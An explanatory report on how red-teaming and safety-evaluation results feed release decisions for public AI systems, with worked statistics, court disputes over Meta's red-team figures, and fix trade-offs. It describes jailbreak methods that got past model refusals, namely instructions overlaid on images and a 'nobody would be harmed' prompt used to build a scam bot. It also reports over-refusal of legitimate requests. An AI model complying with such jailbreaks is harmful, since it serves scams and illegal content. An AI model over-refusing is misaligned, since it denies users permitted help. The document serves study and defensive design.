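# From safety test results to product decisions in AI systems used by the public

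## What safety tests produce and which decisions they feed

Organisations that offer AI systems to the public, from technology companies to health services, test those systems for harmful behaviour before and after release. The tests produce evidence about what goes wrong. The organisations must then decide whether to change the system, limit what it does, withhold it, withdraw it from users, or release it as it stands.

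Most of these systems contain a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to what a user types (the prompt). The product usually also includes written instructions from the developer, a search step that fetches documents, filters on what goes in and comes out, and a screen with buttons and warnings. For this reason, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, separate model-level evaluation, which tests the model's abilities alone, from product-level evaluation, which tests the whole system in the setting where people use it. A good result for the model does not guarantee a good result for the product.

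### Red teaming and its findings

Red teaming means trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The paper then follows the term through American Cold War simulations into computer security, where specialists attack an organisation's defences to test them.

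Red-teamers attack chatbots and image generators mostly by typing. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the process in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews. In most exercises, the organisers assemble a group, give it access to the system, ask it to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the outputs so that developers can reduce the problem and test later models for it. Calling all of this "red-teaming" is common, but some security professionals dispute the name. One told the researchers that much of this work is ordinary checking that should happen before any release, and that a red team exists to find what nobody had considered.

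A red team produces a list of findings, each documenting one failure and the conditions under which it occurs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, breaks each failure into five parts: the system under test, the actor the tester imitates, the procedure that reproduces the failure, the weakness behind it, and the impact. In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers overlaid the malicious instructions on an image.

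In other operations, the Microsoft testers played people in distress rather than attackers, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when someone deliberately extracts it.

A finding shows that a failure can happen, but not how often the same or a similar prompt would cause it, or why the model responded as it did. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful, unless the organisation has a policy detailed enough to settle the case.

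### Safety evaluations and their scores

A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a system's behaviour or dangerous abilities on a fixed set of tasks. It usually produces a number, often a failure rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the system breaks the policy under test. Because the tasks stay the same, a team can compare this month's version with last month's, or its own model with a competitor's. However, a fixed set covers only the harms its makers had already thought of. At Microsoft, partner teams run the standard safety tests while the red team looks for new kinds of harm and for risks specific to one application.

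Testers can turn findings into evaluations. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. For example, in one of the Microsoft cases, testers suspected an image generator of gender bias, so they wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures per prompt begin to show a tendency, whereas a single picture of a male boss would have shown very little. Software that generates attacks and scores the replies makes the line between red teaming and evaluation even less clear, and how far anyone can trust the resulting percentages is a separate statistical question.

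Many product teams have no such testing process. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, mostly other companies' models. Twelve said they start with "vibe checks", informal sessions in which they try the system and see how the answers feel. None ran a comprehensive set of public benchmarks on the finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. The practitioners relied heavily on user feedback and specialists' opinions instead.

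### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

Either method can test what a system can do or whether its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure in the model, around it or in the interface that makes failures less likely or less harmful.

In 2023, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an exercise of the first kind. According to Singh and colleagues, participants played malicious actors planning a biological attack, and the researchers compared plans made with a language model against plans made without one. The picture trick described above is of the second kind, because it got the model to supply what it normally refused.

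Microsoft's testers examined whether a model could run telephone scams. They first got past its refusals with a prompt assuring it that nobody would be harmed. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating a working proof of concept for an automated scammer.

Confusing tests of a model's capabilities with tests of its safeguards leads to bad decisions. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still have the dangerous ability, and a cleverer prompt may bring it out. A weak safeguard matters much less on a model without dangerous abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that if a small model cannot read an encoded message at all, testing whether it obeys malicious instructions in that code is probably a waste of time. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it wants third parties to check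 its claims about both capabilities and mitigations.

### The decisions and the people involved

Seven decisions are open to a team that has a test result in hand.

| Decision | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Accept | Releases or keeps the system as it is, and records the risk that remains |
| Fix | Changes the model, the parts around it or the interface so that the failure becomes rarer or less harmful |
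| Restrict | Removes a function, or stops the system from answering on a topic |
| Limit access | Gives the system only to some users, such as its own staff or vetted professionals |
| Delay | Postpones release until it has more evidence or a better safeguard |
| Cancel | Gives up the release |
| Withdraw | Takes a released system out of use, or returns users to an earlier version |

Accepting a risk can be responsible. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations should know about every risk a red team identifies but need not address them all. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), written by academics and data scientists from companies including Netflix, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gives the example of an AI programming assistant that is weak at one debugging task. The test helps developers fix the weakness, but whether the weakness should block release depends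 on how often users would encounter it and how serious the consequences would be. The paper adds that some rare failures are damaging enough to stop a launch even when average quality has improved.

Developers may also make several decisions together and revise them later. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of a model trained for long-running tasks, which it had given to a limited group inside the company. In use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and user controls, and then restored limited access. A later OpenAI page, *Managing frontier AI risk*, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections, so these decisions can arise well before a model reaches the public.

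Testers look for failures and document them. Engineers trace the causes and change the system, and designers decide what users see and what they can do. Policy staff write the rules for what counts as a failure. A product lead weighs a repair against the schedule and the product's usefulness. In larger organisations, a review body outside the product team examines the evidence, and the board is accountable for the organisation as a whole.

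Organisations divide the work of finding and fixing problems differently. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to develop the remedies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China and found that the same people often did both jobs. One interviewee planned the attacks, ran them, wrote the report and proposed the improvements. This arrangement shortens the path from problem to repair but removes an independent check. The researchers also found that testing often took place when the product was finished and about to go public, when changing the basic design is expensive.

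These people may also mean different things by a good result. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees called a meeting to clarify what everyone was measuring, and found that the designers and product managers had been talking about the user's experience while the AI engineers were talking about something else. They settled on the measure that met the least objection, "groundedness", which is whether an answer is based on the documents the customer supplied.

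### One finding, from note to retest

In an invented example, a public health agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about common medicines. A tester plays a tired parent and asks how much fever syrup to give a small child. The chatbot replies with the adult dose. The tester records the chatbot's version, the kind of user she was imitating, her exact words, the reply, and the possible harm of a child taking too much. She repeats the conversation with different wording and gets the same failure.

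A pharmacist on the policy staff confirms that the dose is dangerous. The agency needs a human specialist for this judgment. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a language model can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in fields like medicine.

Next the engineers look for the cause. The model may have overlooked the word "child". The search step may have fetched the wrong leaflet, or the developer's instructions may require such short answers that the chatbot never asks about age. Many real teams get stuck at this point. Of the 19 people Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had been unable to turn evaluation data into a concrete improvement, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One interviewee explained that the fault may lie in a combination of six components, so the team must build a separate set of tests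 to locate it.

The agency's engineers find that the search step fetched the adult leaflet. They can repair the search. They can also add a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed, to block any reply that contains a child's dose, or they can stop the chatbot from discussing children's medicines altogether. After talking to the pharmacist and a designer, the product lead chooses to repair the search and change the reply. The chatbot now asks for the child's age and weight, then shows the official dosing table with a link to a pharmacist instead of composing a dose itself.

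After the change, the tester repeats the original conversation, varies it, and tries other medicines. She also asks harmless questions that resemble the dangerous one, such as an adult asking about his own dose, because the change may have caused over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. Majumdar and colleagues describe the same general process of tracking an issue, setting its priority, fixing it, and verifying that the fix has created no new problem. They argue that red teaming without this process is only for show. One pass may not be enough, and Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

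If the chatbot passes, the team adds the conversation to the fixed evaluation it runs on every later version. If it fails, the engineers try again, or the product lead reconsiders whether the chatbot should handle children's medicines at all.

### Why a result does not settle the decision

The tester's note showed that the chatbot could give a dangerous dose, but it didn't settle what to change. To decide that, the agency had to judge how much harm it would accept and how valuable the service was to its users. A parent awake at night may have no pharmacist to ask, and if the chatbot is removed, some parents will turn to a worse source. If the agency had built the same tool only for pharmacists, who would probably notice an adult dose in an answer about a toddler, it could reasonably have chosen a less drastic change.

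Safety testing requires judgement even before there is a result. Singh and colleagues point out that somebody must first decide what counts as a failure, which is a decision about norms and about whose interests the test protects. Setting the threshold also requires judgement. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish between choosing what to measure, how to measure it and what level is good enough, and the last choice embeds values that no measurement can supply. The interviewee whose team had settled on groundedness asked her colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 and whether they would pull the product if the scores were bad, but nobody answered.

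Some organisations write down in advance how test results will affect release decisions, either as release criteria or, for the most capable models, as published safety frameworks. Even then, test scores are one input among several. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations alongside outside research, market analyses, consultation with experts, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

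The first of three questions about this work is how test results become product decisions when the evidence is uncertain and there are several possible remedies. Another is what is gained from human-centred design, which means designing from evidence about the people affected and testing repeatedly with them. There is room for it, since few of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed drew on research with users, and the interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were protecting.

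It is unclear whether commercial pressure leads companies to disregard test results. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described the response to problems that surface late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." In autumn 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This evidence is an anecdote and an allegation, and OpenAI's own report that it paused access to a model that year because of how the model had behaved points the other way.

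## Reading a test result

Suppose that the health agency with the medicines chatbot asks it 500 questions about fever syrup for small children, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose 10 times. The failure rate is 2%. The agency wants to know how many children may come to harm, and for that it needs more than the test. It must also estimate how many parents ask such questions, how often the chatbot fails when the person asking is a parent and not a tester, and how many parents follow a wrong answer without checking the bottle. As a formula:

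harm per week = relevant conversations per week × failure rate in real use × share of failures that lead to harm

Any of these factors may be wrong by ten times or more, so the estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Writing them down still helps the team see which one it knows least about.

### From a rate to a number of failures

A low failure rate can still mean many failures if a system is widely used. If a large general chatbot has 10 million conversations a week about children's medicines and recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a week. If one parent in twenty follows the answer without checking, 50 children a week receive the wrong dose. If the health agency's chatbot has 20,000 such conversations a week, the same rates would lead to two dangerous answers a week and a child receiving a wrong dose about once every ten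 weeks. The failure rate must be calculated from relevant conversations only, because including those about recipes and homework would lower it without making any child safer.

Repeated attempts also turn a small failure rate into a large chance of at least one failure. If each attempt fails with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that the system behaves correctly k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% failure rate, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting the forbidden answer at least once, since 0.98^50 is about 0.36. After 114 attempts, the chance is 90%.

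Real attempts are often not independent. A 2% failure rate can mean that every prompt fails one time in fifty, or that one prompt in fifty fails every time. In the first case, repeating any prompt raises the chance of at least one failure, as the formula predicts. In the second, repeating a safe prompt never works, but anyone who finds a prompt that fails can reuse it and post it online. A team can tell these cases apart by running each prompt many times and reporting each prompt's failure rate. Attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, so their chances may rise with each attempt.

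### What a small test can rule out

If the agency repairs the chatbot and sees no failures in 300 new trials, the true failure rate may still be about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the rule of three, the upper limit of the true rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 clean trials. Few teams can write that many realistic conversations, and fewer still can read all the replies.

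Chance also affects comparisons between versions. Suppose the old version fails 10 times in 500 trials and the new one fails 15 times in 500, so the observed failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the swing that chance alone produces) is √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.03 × 0.97/500), which is almost exactly one percentage point, about the same as the observed difference. Two versions with identical true rates would differ by five or more failures in roughly a third of such comparisons. To have a good chance of detecting a real change from 2% to 3%, the team would need about 3,800 trials of each version.

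These calculations treat the trials as independent. If the 500 trials are ten rewordings of each of 50 questions, the team has less information than 500 independent trials would give, because rewordings of the same question tend to pass or fail together.

A result within the noise also doesn't prove that the new version is as safe as the old one. In this example, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a one-point fall to a three-point rise. If the fault could injure a child, it is usually sensible to run more trials.

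### Attackers and ordinary users

The 2% failure rate came from questions that a red-teamer chose. Red-teamers pick subjects where they expect trouble, rephrase requests the system refuses, and build on whatever works. The rate measures how often the system fails when someone is trying to make it fail, which most users aren't doing.

The failure rate across users' conversations is an average over the different kinds of conversation, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a deliberate attack, and the chatbot fails in 60% of attacks and in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.07%. Quoting the red-team result of 60% as the overall rate would overstate it by a factor of more than 800. But about six of every seven failures come from attacks, so a team that dismissed the red-team result as unrealistic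 would ignore most of the failures.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of users who attack the system, which a team can only guess before release. Who those users are also matters. An adult who persuades a chatbot to say something vile has mostly harmed himself, if anyone, but a fourteen-year-old who does the same may need protection from the result.

### The dispute over Meta's red-team figures

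Lawyers argued over red-team rates of this kind in a New Mexico courtroom in February 2026. The state's attorney general had sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young people. Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist and expert witness for the state, cited an internal Meta red-team report from June 2025. The report gave failure rates of 66.8%, 63.6% and 54.8%, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

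McCoy took the figures as evidence that Meta's chatbots did not protect children. NYU Tandon, his university's engineering school, wrote in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* that the tests showed the chatbots violating content policies "up to 67% of the time". According to MLex's *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, he also told the court that internal documents showed Meta releasing chatbot features without proper testing.

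Meta replied that it had not launched the product in the report, and that the purpose of red teaming is to elicit failures.

The second half of Meta's reply is correct but incomplete. "Of the time" suggests ordinary use, but these were shares of test attempts, and nobody can infer from them how often a teenager chatting on Instagram would have received a forbidden reply. Still, a rate of two in three is informative even for attacks. At 66.8% per attempt, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time, so a user who tried the same sort of prompt would seldom have needed persistence or skill. How many users would have tried it depends on what the prompts were. The rate is much stronger evidence about ordinary teenagers if the prompts were the kind of thing a curious fifteen-year-old types than if they were elaborate tricks.

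The first half of the reply matters more. If Meta tested a product, got these results and held the product back, the testing served its purpose, and the figures don't measure what children encountered on the chatbots they were actually using. McCoy's other claim, about features that Meta did release, requires separate evidence, either the failure rates of the released versions or proof that nobody had measured them. This claim and Meta's reply could both be true, since they concern different products. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes a filing from the case that contains allegations about what Meta's leadership decided, which is a separate question from how to read the percentages.

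The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. That verdict concerned what Meta had told young users about the risks of its platforms, so it did not settle what the red-team rates meant. The judge's August 2026 ruling, published as the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), was more relevant. Another expert, Brian Levine, had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. The judge observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evade its age checks, yet the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He wrote that malicious or mischievous use was "reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent users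 under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such exchanges with minors.

By that reasoning, a developer whose users include teenagers cannot assume in its estimate that the share of attacks is close to zero, because some of the behaviour that a red team imitates is ordinary for teenagers.

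### How instructions change what testers find

Even a rate from deliberate attacks depends partly on what the organisers told the attackers to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a review and an experiment.

The review collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and compared their instructions, which ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some only asked testers to make the system behave badly, while others named one area of risk and defined every category within it.

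The researchers took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The broadest level named only the area, such as physical harm. The middle level narrowed this to loss of life, and the most specific level added an example, making a named poison. One attacking model wrote and refined 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers aimed them at five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker and its method never changed, so differences in results on the same target had to come from the instructions or from chance.

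| Property of the instructions | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in the middle / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Results for individual models and types of harm differ more than the averages do. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models tested, broad instructions about physical harm produced a failure rate of 13.9%, compared with 5.3% for the most specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm outright triggers refusals that vaguer attacks avoid. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions produced the highest failure rate.

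After adjusting for the other factors, the researchers estimate that a typical change in the area of harm shifts the odds of a failure by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifts them by 1.31. The area of harm therefore mattered almost as much as the target model. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

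The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the rest. The researchers assigned the area of harm and the level of detail themselves, but examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so some other feature of those texts may explain the difference. No people took part, and human testers may follow instructions less literally than a model does or bring ideas of their own.

If a test report shows few failures in one area, the system may be strong there, or the instructions may have led testers to focus elsewhere. If last quarter's instructions included examples and this quarter's do not, a fall in the failure rate from 21% to 15% may have nothing to do with the engineers' work. Feffer and colleagues conclude that organisations should publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe them where the exact text could help an attacker.

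### Who decides what counts as harmful

The rate also depends on how testers define a failure. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how people who work with red-teaming datasets arrive at that definition. These datasets are collections of prompts or conversations designed to provoke harmful replies. The team found 107 suitable people on two public sites where researchers share data and code, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had been downloaded or cited most. Twenty-two accepted, of whom 12 had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts for common themes.

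Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search. A few of the endless possible prompts break the model, and the task is to find as many different ones as possible, which one participant called "a very hard exploration problem". They judged their work by how often attacks succeeded and how varied the attacks were. The other two came from language processing, where researchers have long trained software to recognise offensive text. They started with labelled examples of harm and measured how accurately a system matched the labels. The first group can report a high success rate without having thought much about whether each success would hurt anyone. The second group defines harm explicitly but doesn't count anything outside its labels.

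Definitions of harm also differ between datasets. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used ones. In one from Anthropic, harm is whatever human raters judged harmful when they compared replies. In AdvBench, it is anything that violates the model's own safety rules, and in HarmBench, it is whatever falls into a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. The same reply could therefore fail one test and pass another. People who reuse a dataset adopt its makers' definition, and often their assumption that users write in English.

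The researchers conclude that practitioners tend to overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and the particular user. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages and replies. A red-team rate is therefore not an upper limit when estimating harm. A chatbot that refuses a shocking request in one message may gradually start to comply over a long conversation, and a lonely user may have that conversation without meaning to attack the system.

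Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and one was in high school. Only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry agreed to take part. The study is therefore better evidence about the people who build shared datasets than about safety teams at large companies. Those teams may well have more detailed policies, but any team that uses a public dataset also adopts its definition.

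### Errors by automated graders

Most large tests use a language model to judge the replies, because people cannot read them all. In the experiment on instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a failure. They discarded about 1,700 of the 22,500 attempts because the target models had not responded properly. The cutoff and the discarded attempts both affect the published rates. The researchers acknowledge that their figures also depend on this one grader and mix harms of different severity.

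A grader can miss bad replies and flag good ones. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 replies from the health agency's chatbot are dangerous, a grader that catches 90% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones will flag 90 dangerous replies and 297 safe ones. The agency would report a failure rate of 3.9% when the true rate is 1%, and fewer than one in four flags would be correct. If the engineers then halved the true rate, the reported rate would fall only to 3.4%, and they might abandon a repair that had worked.

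If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the reported rate. Let r be the reported rate, s the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The true rate is then (r − f)/(s − f), which here is (0.0387 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 1%. To find s and f, people must label a sample of replies by hand without seeing the grader's verdicts, and any errors in their labels will affect the correction. A small error in f can also change the result a lot. If the team believed that f was 2% when it was really 3%, it would calculate a true rate of 2.1%, more than double the correct figure.

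Checking only the flagged replies removes false alarms but doesn't catch the dangerous replies the grader missed. In this example, the grader passed about 9,600 replies, including 10 dangerous ones. A reviewer who read 500 of the passed replies at random would more likely than not find none of the 10.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes with every version. If the new chatbot opens each answer with advice to see a pharmacist but then gives the wrong dose, a grader that takes the opening as a sign of caution will record an improvement even though children are no safer. Automated attacks add another problem when the attacker revises its prompt after each attempt to raise the grader's score, because some of the resulting prompts will fool the grader without producing anything harmful. For medical answers in particular, where Microsoft's red team found model graders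 less reliable, a pharmacist should label part of the sample.

### Ranking the findings

A large test produces more findings than a team can fix at once. Teams commonly rank them by how bad the harm would be, how likely it is in real use, how many people are exposed, and whether anyone can undo it. Reversibility should be a separate criterion because a team can correct a reversible harm after release but has to prevent an irreversible one beforehand.

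Suppose that the health agency scores three findings from 1 to 5 on each question, with 5 the worst, and multiplies the scores.

| Finding | Severity | Likelihood | Number exposed | Irreversibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an adult dose for a small child | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Gives wrong opening hours for pharmacies | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Reveals users' medicine lists in response to a trick prompt | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

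The multiplied scores for a child's possible death and a wasted trip to the pharmacy are the same. Multiplying counts a severity of 5 as five times a severity of 1, but the agency chose those numbers only to rank harms, and no number of wasted trips is as bad as a child's death. A safer method is to set aside every finding that involves possible grave and permanent harm, judge each one individually, and use the scores to rank the rest.

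The likelihood column is the easiest to get wrong. The trick prompt scores 1 because hardly any user would type it. But if it works every time, a single attacker could publish every user's list, so it doesn't matter how few ordinary users would try it. With a likelihood of 5, the multiplied score would be 500. The fever-syrup finding's likelihood score of 1 may also be based on thin evidence, since a team that saw no failures in 300 trials cannot exclude a failure rate of 1%, which would be alarming for this harm.

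Averages can hide a group of people who bear most of the risk. If the chatbot fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations overall, but all the failures occur in a language that accounts for 1% of conversations, speakers of that language face a rate of 1 in 100. A score for the whole population would put the finding near the bottom of the list. The agency should calculate the rate separately for each group it has reason to worry about, though smaller groups mean fewer trials and wider uncertainty.

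Scorers also disagree, and a scorer who wants to meet a launch date can lower the product of the scores from 100 to 50 by changing one 4 to a 2. This is harder to do unnoticed when each score has a written reason and the pharmacist, the engineer and the product lead score the finding separately before comparing their numbers.

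## Choosing the fix: retrain, filter, restrict or remove

The health agency has ranked its findings and must now decide how to fix each one. It can change the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), a classifier, or the product's rules about who may ask what, or it can remove the feature. The times and costs below are rough because they depend on the system and who controls it.

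| Place of the fix | Speed | Cost | How well it generalises | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weeks or months | High: examples, computing, and a full round of tests | Often to new wordings and other languages | Changes behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Standing instructions | Hours or days | Low | To cases the model recognises as the one described | Long conversations or invented stories weaken their effect |
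| Classifier | Days for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Moderate: labelled examples, and a check on every message | To requests that resemble its examples | False alarms, and misses when someone disguises a request |
| Limits on topics, sites, session length or age | Days or weeks | Low to build, higher in lost uses | To unknown attacks as well, where the limit holds | Harmless uses disappear, and people get round the limit |
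| Removal | Hours, if the team has built a switch | The whole value of the feature | Completely, for that feature | Users turn to a worse source |

Some faults need an ordinary software repair instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing product whose outdated component let a specially made file reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. They also mention a flaw that let eavesdroppers reconstruct encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the pieces sent. Retraining the model would not have fixed this flaw, which required a more secure way of sending the replies.

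### Changing the model or its instructions

To retrain a model, engineers collect examples of the failure, reward better replies, and test the result. Training can also improve replies in cases the examples don't cover. Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3.5, a small language model, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Its refusals held up surprisingly well in all four languages, although Microsoft had done the later stage of training only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training text need further study.

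Training is also hard to target because its effects spread. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous Sonnet, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards at release, compares Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 on 61 malicious prompts and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each run 10 times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious attempts and helped with 91.6% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% and helped with 99.8%. Sonnet 5 therefore refused the equivalent of about two more malicious prompts out of 61 than Opus 5, but helped with about five fewer permitted ones.

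Many teams build on another company's model and cannot retrain it, but they can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Anthropic measured the effect of its own system prompt by testing each model alone and then with the prompt used on claude.ai, its consumer service. It tested with one set of harmful requests and another set that was sensitive but appropriate to answer. Both sets covered 16 policy areas and seven languages.

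| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: alone / with instructions | Harmless requests refused: alone / with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% / 98.51% | 0.01% / 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% / 98.79% | 0.35% / 0.55% |

With the instructions, every model gave fewer harmful replies but refused more harmless requests. Opus 5's failure rate fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose about fivefold. The instructions may not explain the whole change, because Opus 5 always reasons at length before it replies on claude.ai. Anthropic averaged the results for the model alone over runs with and without that reasoning.

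In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that Opus 5 handled appropriately throughout rose from 69% to 90% with instructions, with a margin of error of nine points on each figure. But instructions protect only the product that contains them. A company that builds a counselling app on the same model starts from about 69% unless it writes comparable instructions. Instructions also depend on the model recognising the situation, and Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as fiction, role play or a mock-up.

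### Closing off part of the product

Limits on the product can stop attacks that no tester has thought of, but some limits are more reliable than others. Ordinary software can block a listed website whatever the user types. A ban on a topic is less reliable because it usually depends on a classifier, or a model following an instruction, to recognise the topic, and both make mistakes.

The case for limiting session length rests on the gap between single-message and whole-conversation test results. On its own, Opus 5 handled 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm safely, compared with 69% of whole conversations. This suggests that shorter conversations give the model fewer chances to respond unsafely, but the gap does not measure how fast behaviour worsens, because the two tests use different prompts and standards. A limit that ends the session while someone is describing thoughts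 of suicide could also do harm, so it would need an exception or a way to reach a person.

Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, but teenagers evade age checks, as Meta pointed out in the New Mexico trial. A developer that relies on an age limit therefore still needs to know how its system behaves with a fifteen-year-old.

Removing a feature is the surest fix, but it is also the hardest on users who needed the feature. A team can often remove just the dangerous step, as the health agency did when it replaced the chatbot's composed doses with the official table. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that red-teamers question the plan before anyone builds the system, including whether the problem needs AI at all. It is easier to leave a dosing table out of a chatbot at that stage than to take it away from parents who have come to rely on it.

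### Setting a classifier

A classifier gives each message a score, and the team chooses how high the score must be to flag the message. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and the team can choose between two settings. The stricter setting requires a higher score to flag a message.

| | Broad setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 95% | 80% |
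| Harmless conversations flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful conversations stopped | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 7.4% |

The broad setting stops 15 more harmful conversations and interrupts about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each additional harmful conversation stopped. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a product decision that should depend mostly on the severity of the harm. Interrupting 600 harmless conversations is clearly justified to block instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, but clearly not to block a crude joke.

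The harm from a false alarm depends on what the user sees next. If the medicines chatbot answers a flagged question with the official dosing table, a wrongly flagged parent loses a few seconds. If it only refuses, some parents will guess the dose. If every harmful conversation leads to one dangerous dose, and one in 600 wrongly refused parents guesses a dangerous dose, the broad setting causes as much harm as it prevents.

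False alarms also affect some users more than others. If nurses account for 20,000 of the million conversations and receive half of the false alarms at the broad setting, the classifier interrupts a quarter of their conversations, compared with 1% across all users. The agency might find the rate for nurses unacceptable even if it accepts the overall rate.

If staff review the flags at three minutes each, the broad setting would require about 505 hours of work and the stricter one 54. The team should revisit the choice when it learns how common harmful conversations are. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful instead of 100, the broad setting would interrupt only about 60 harmless conversations for each additional harmful one it stopped.

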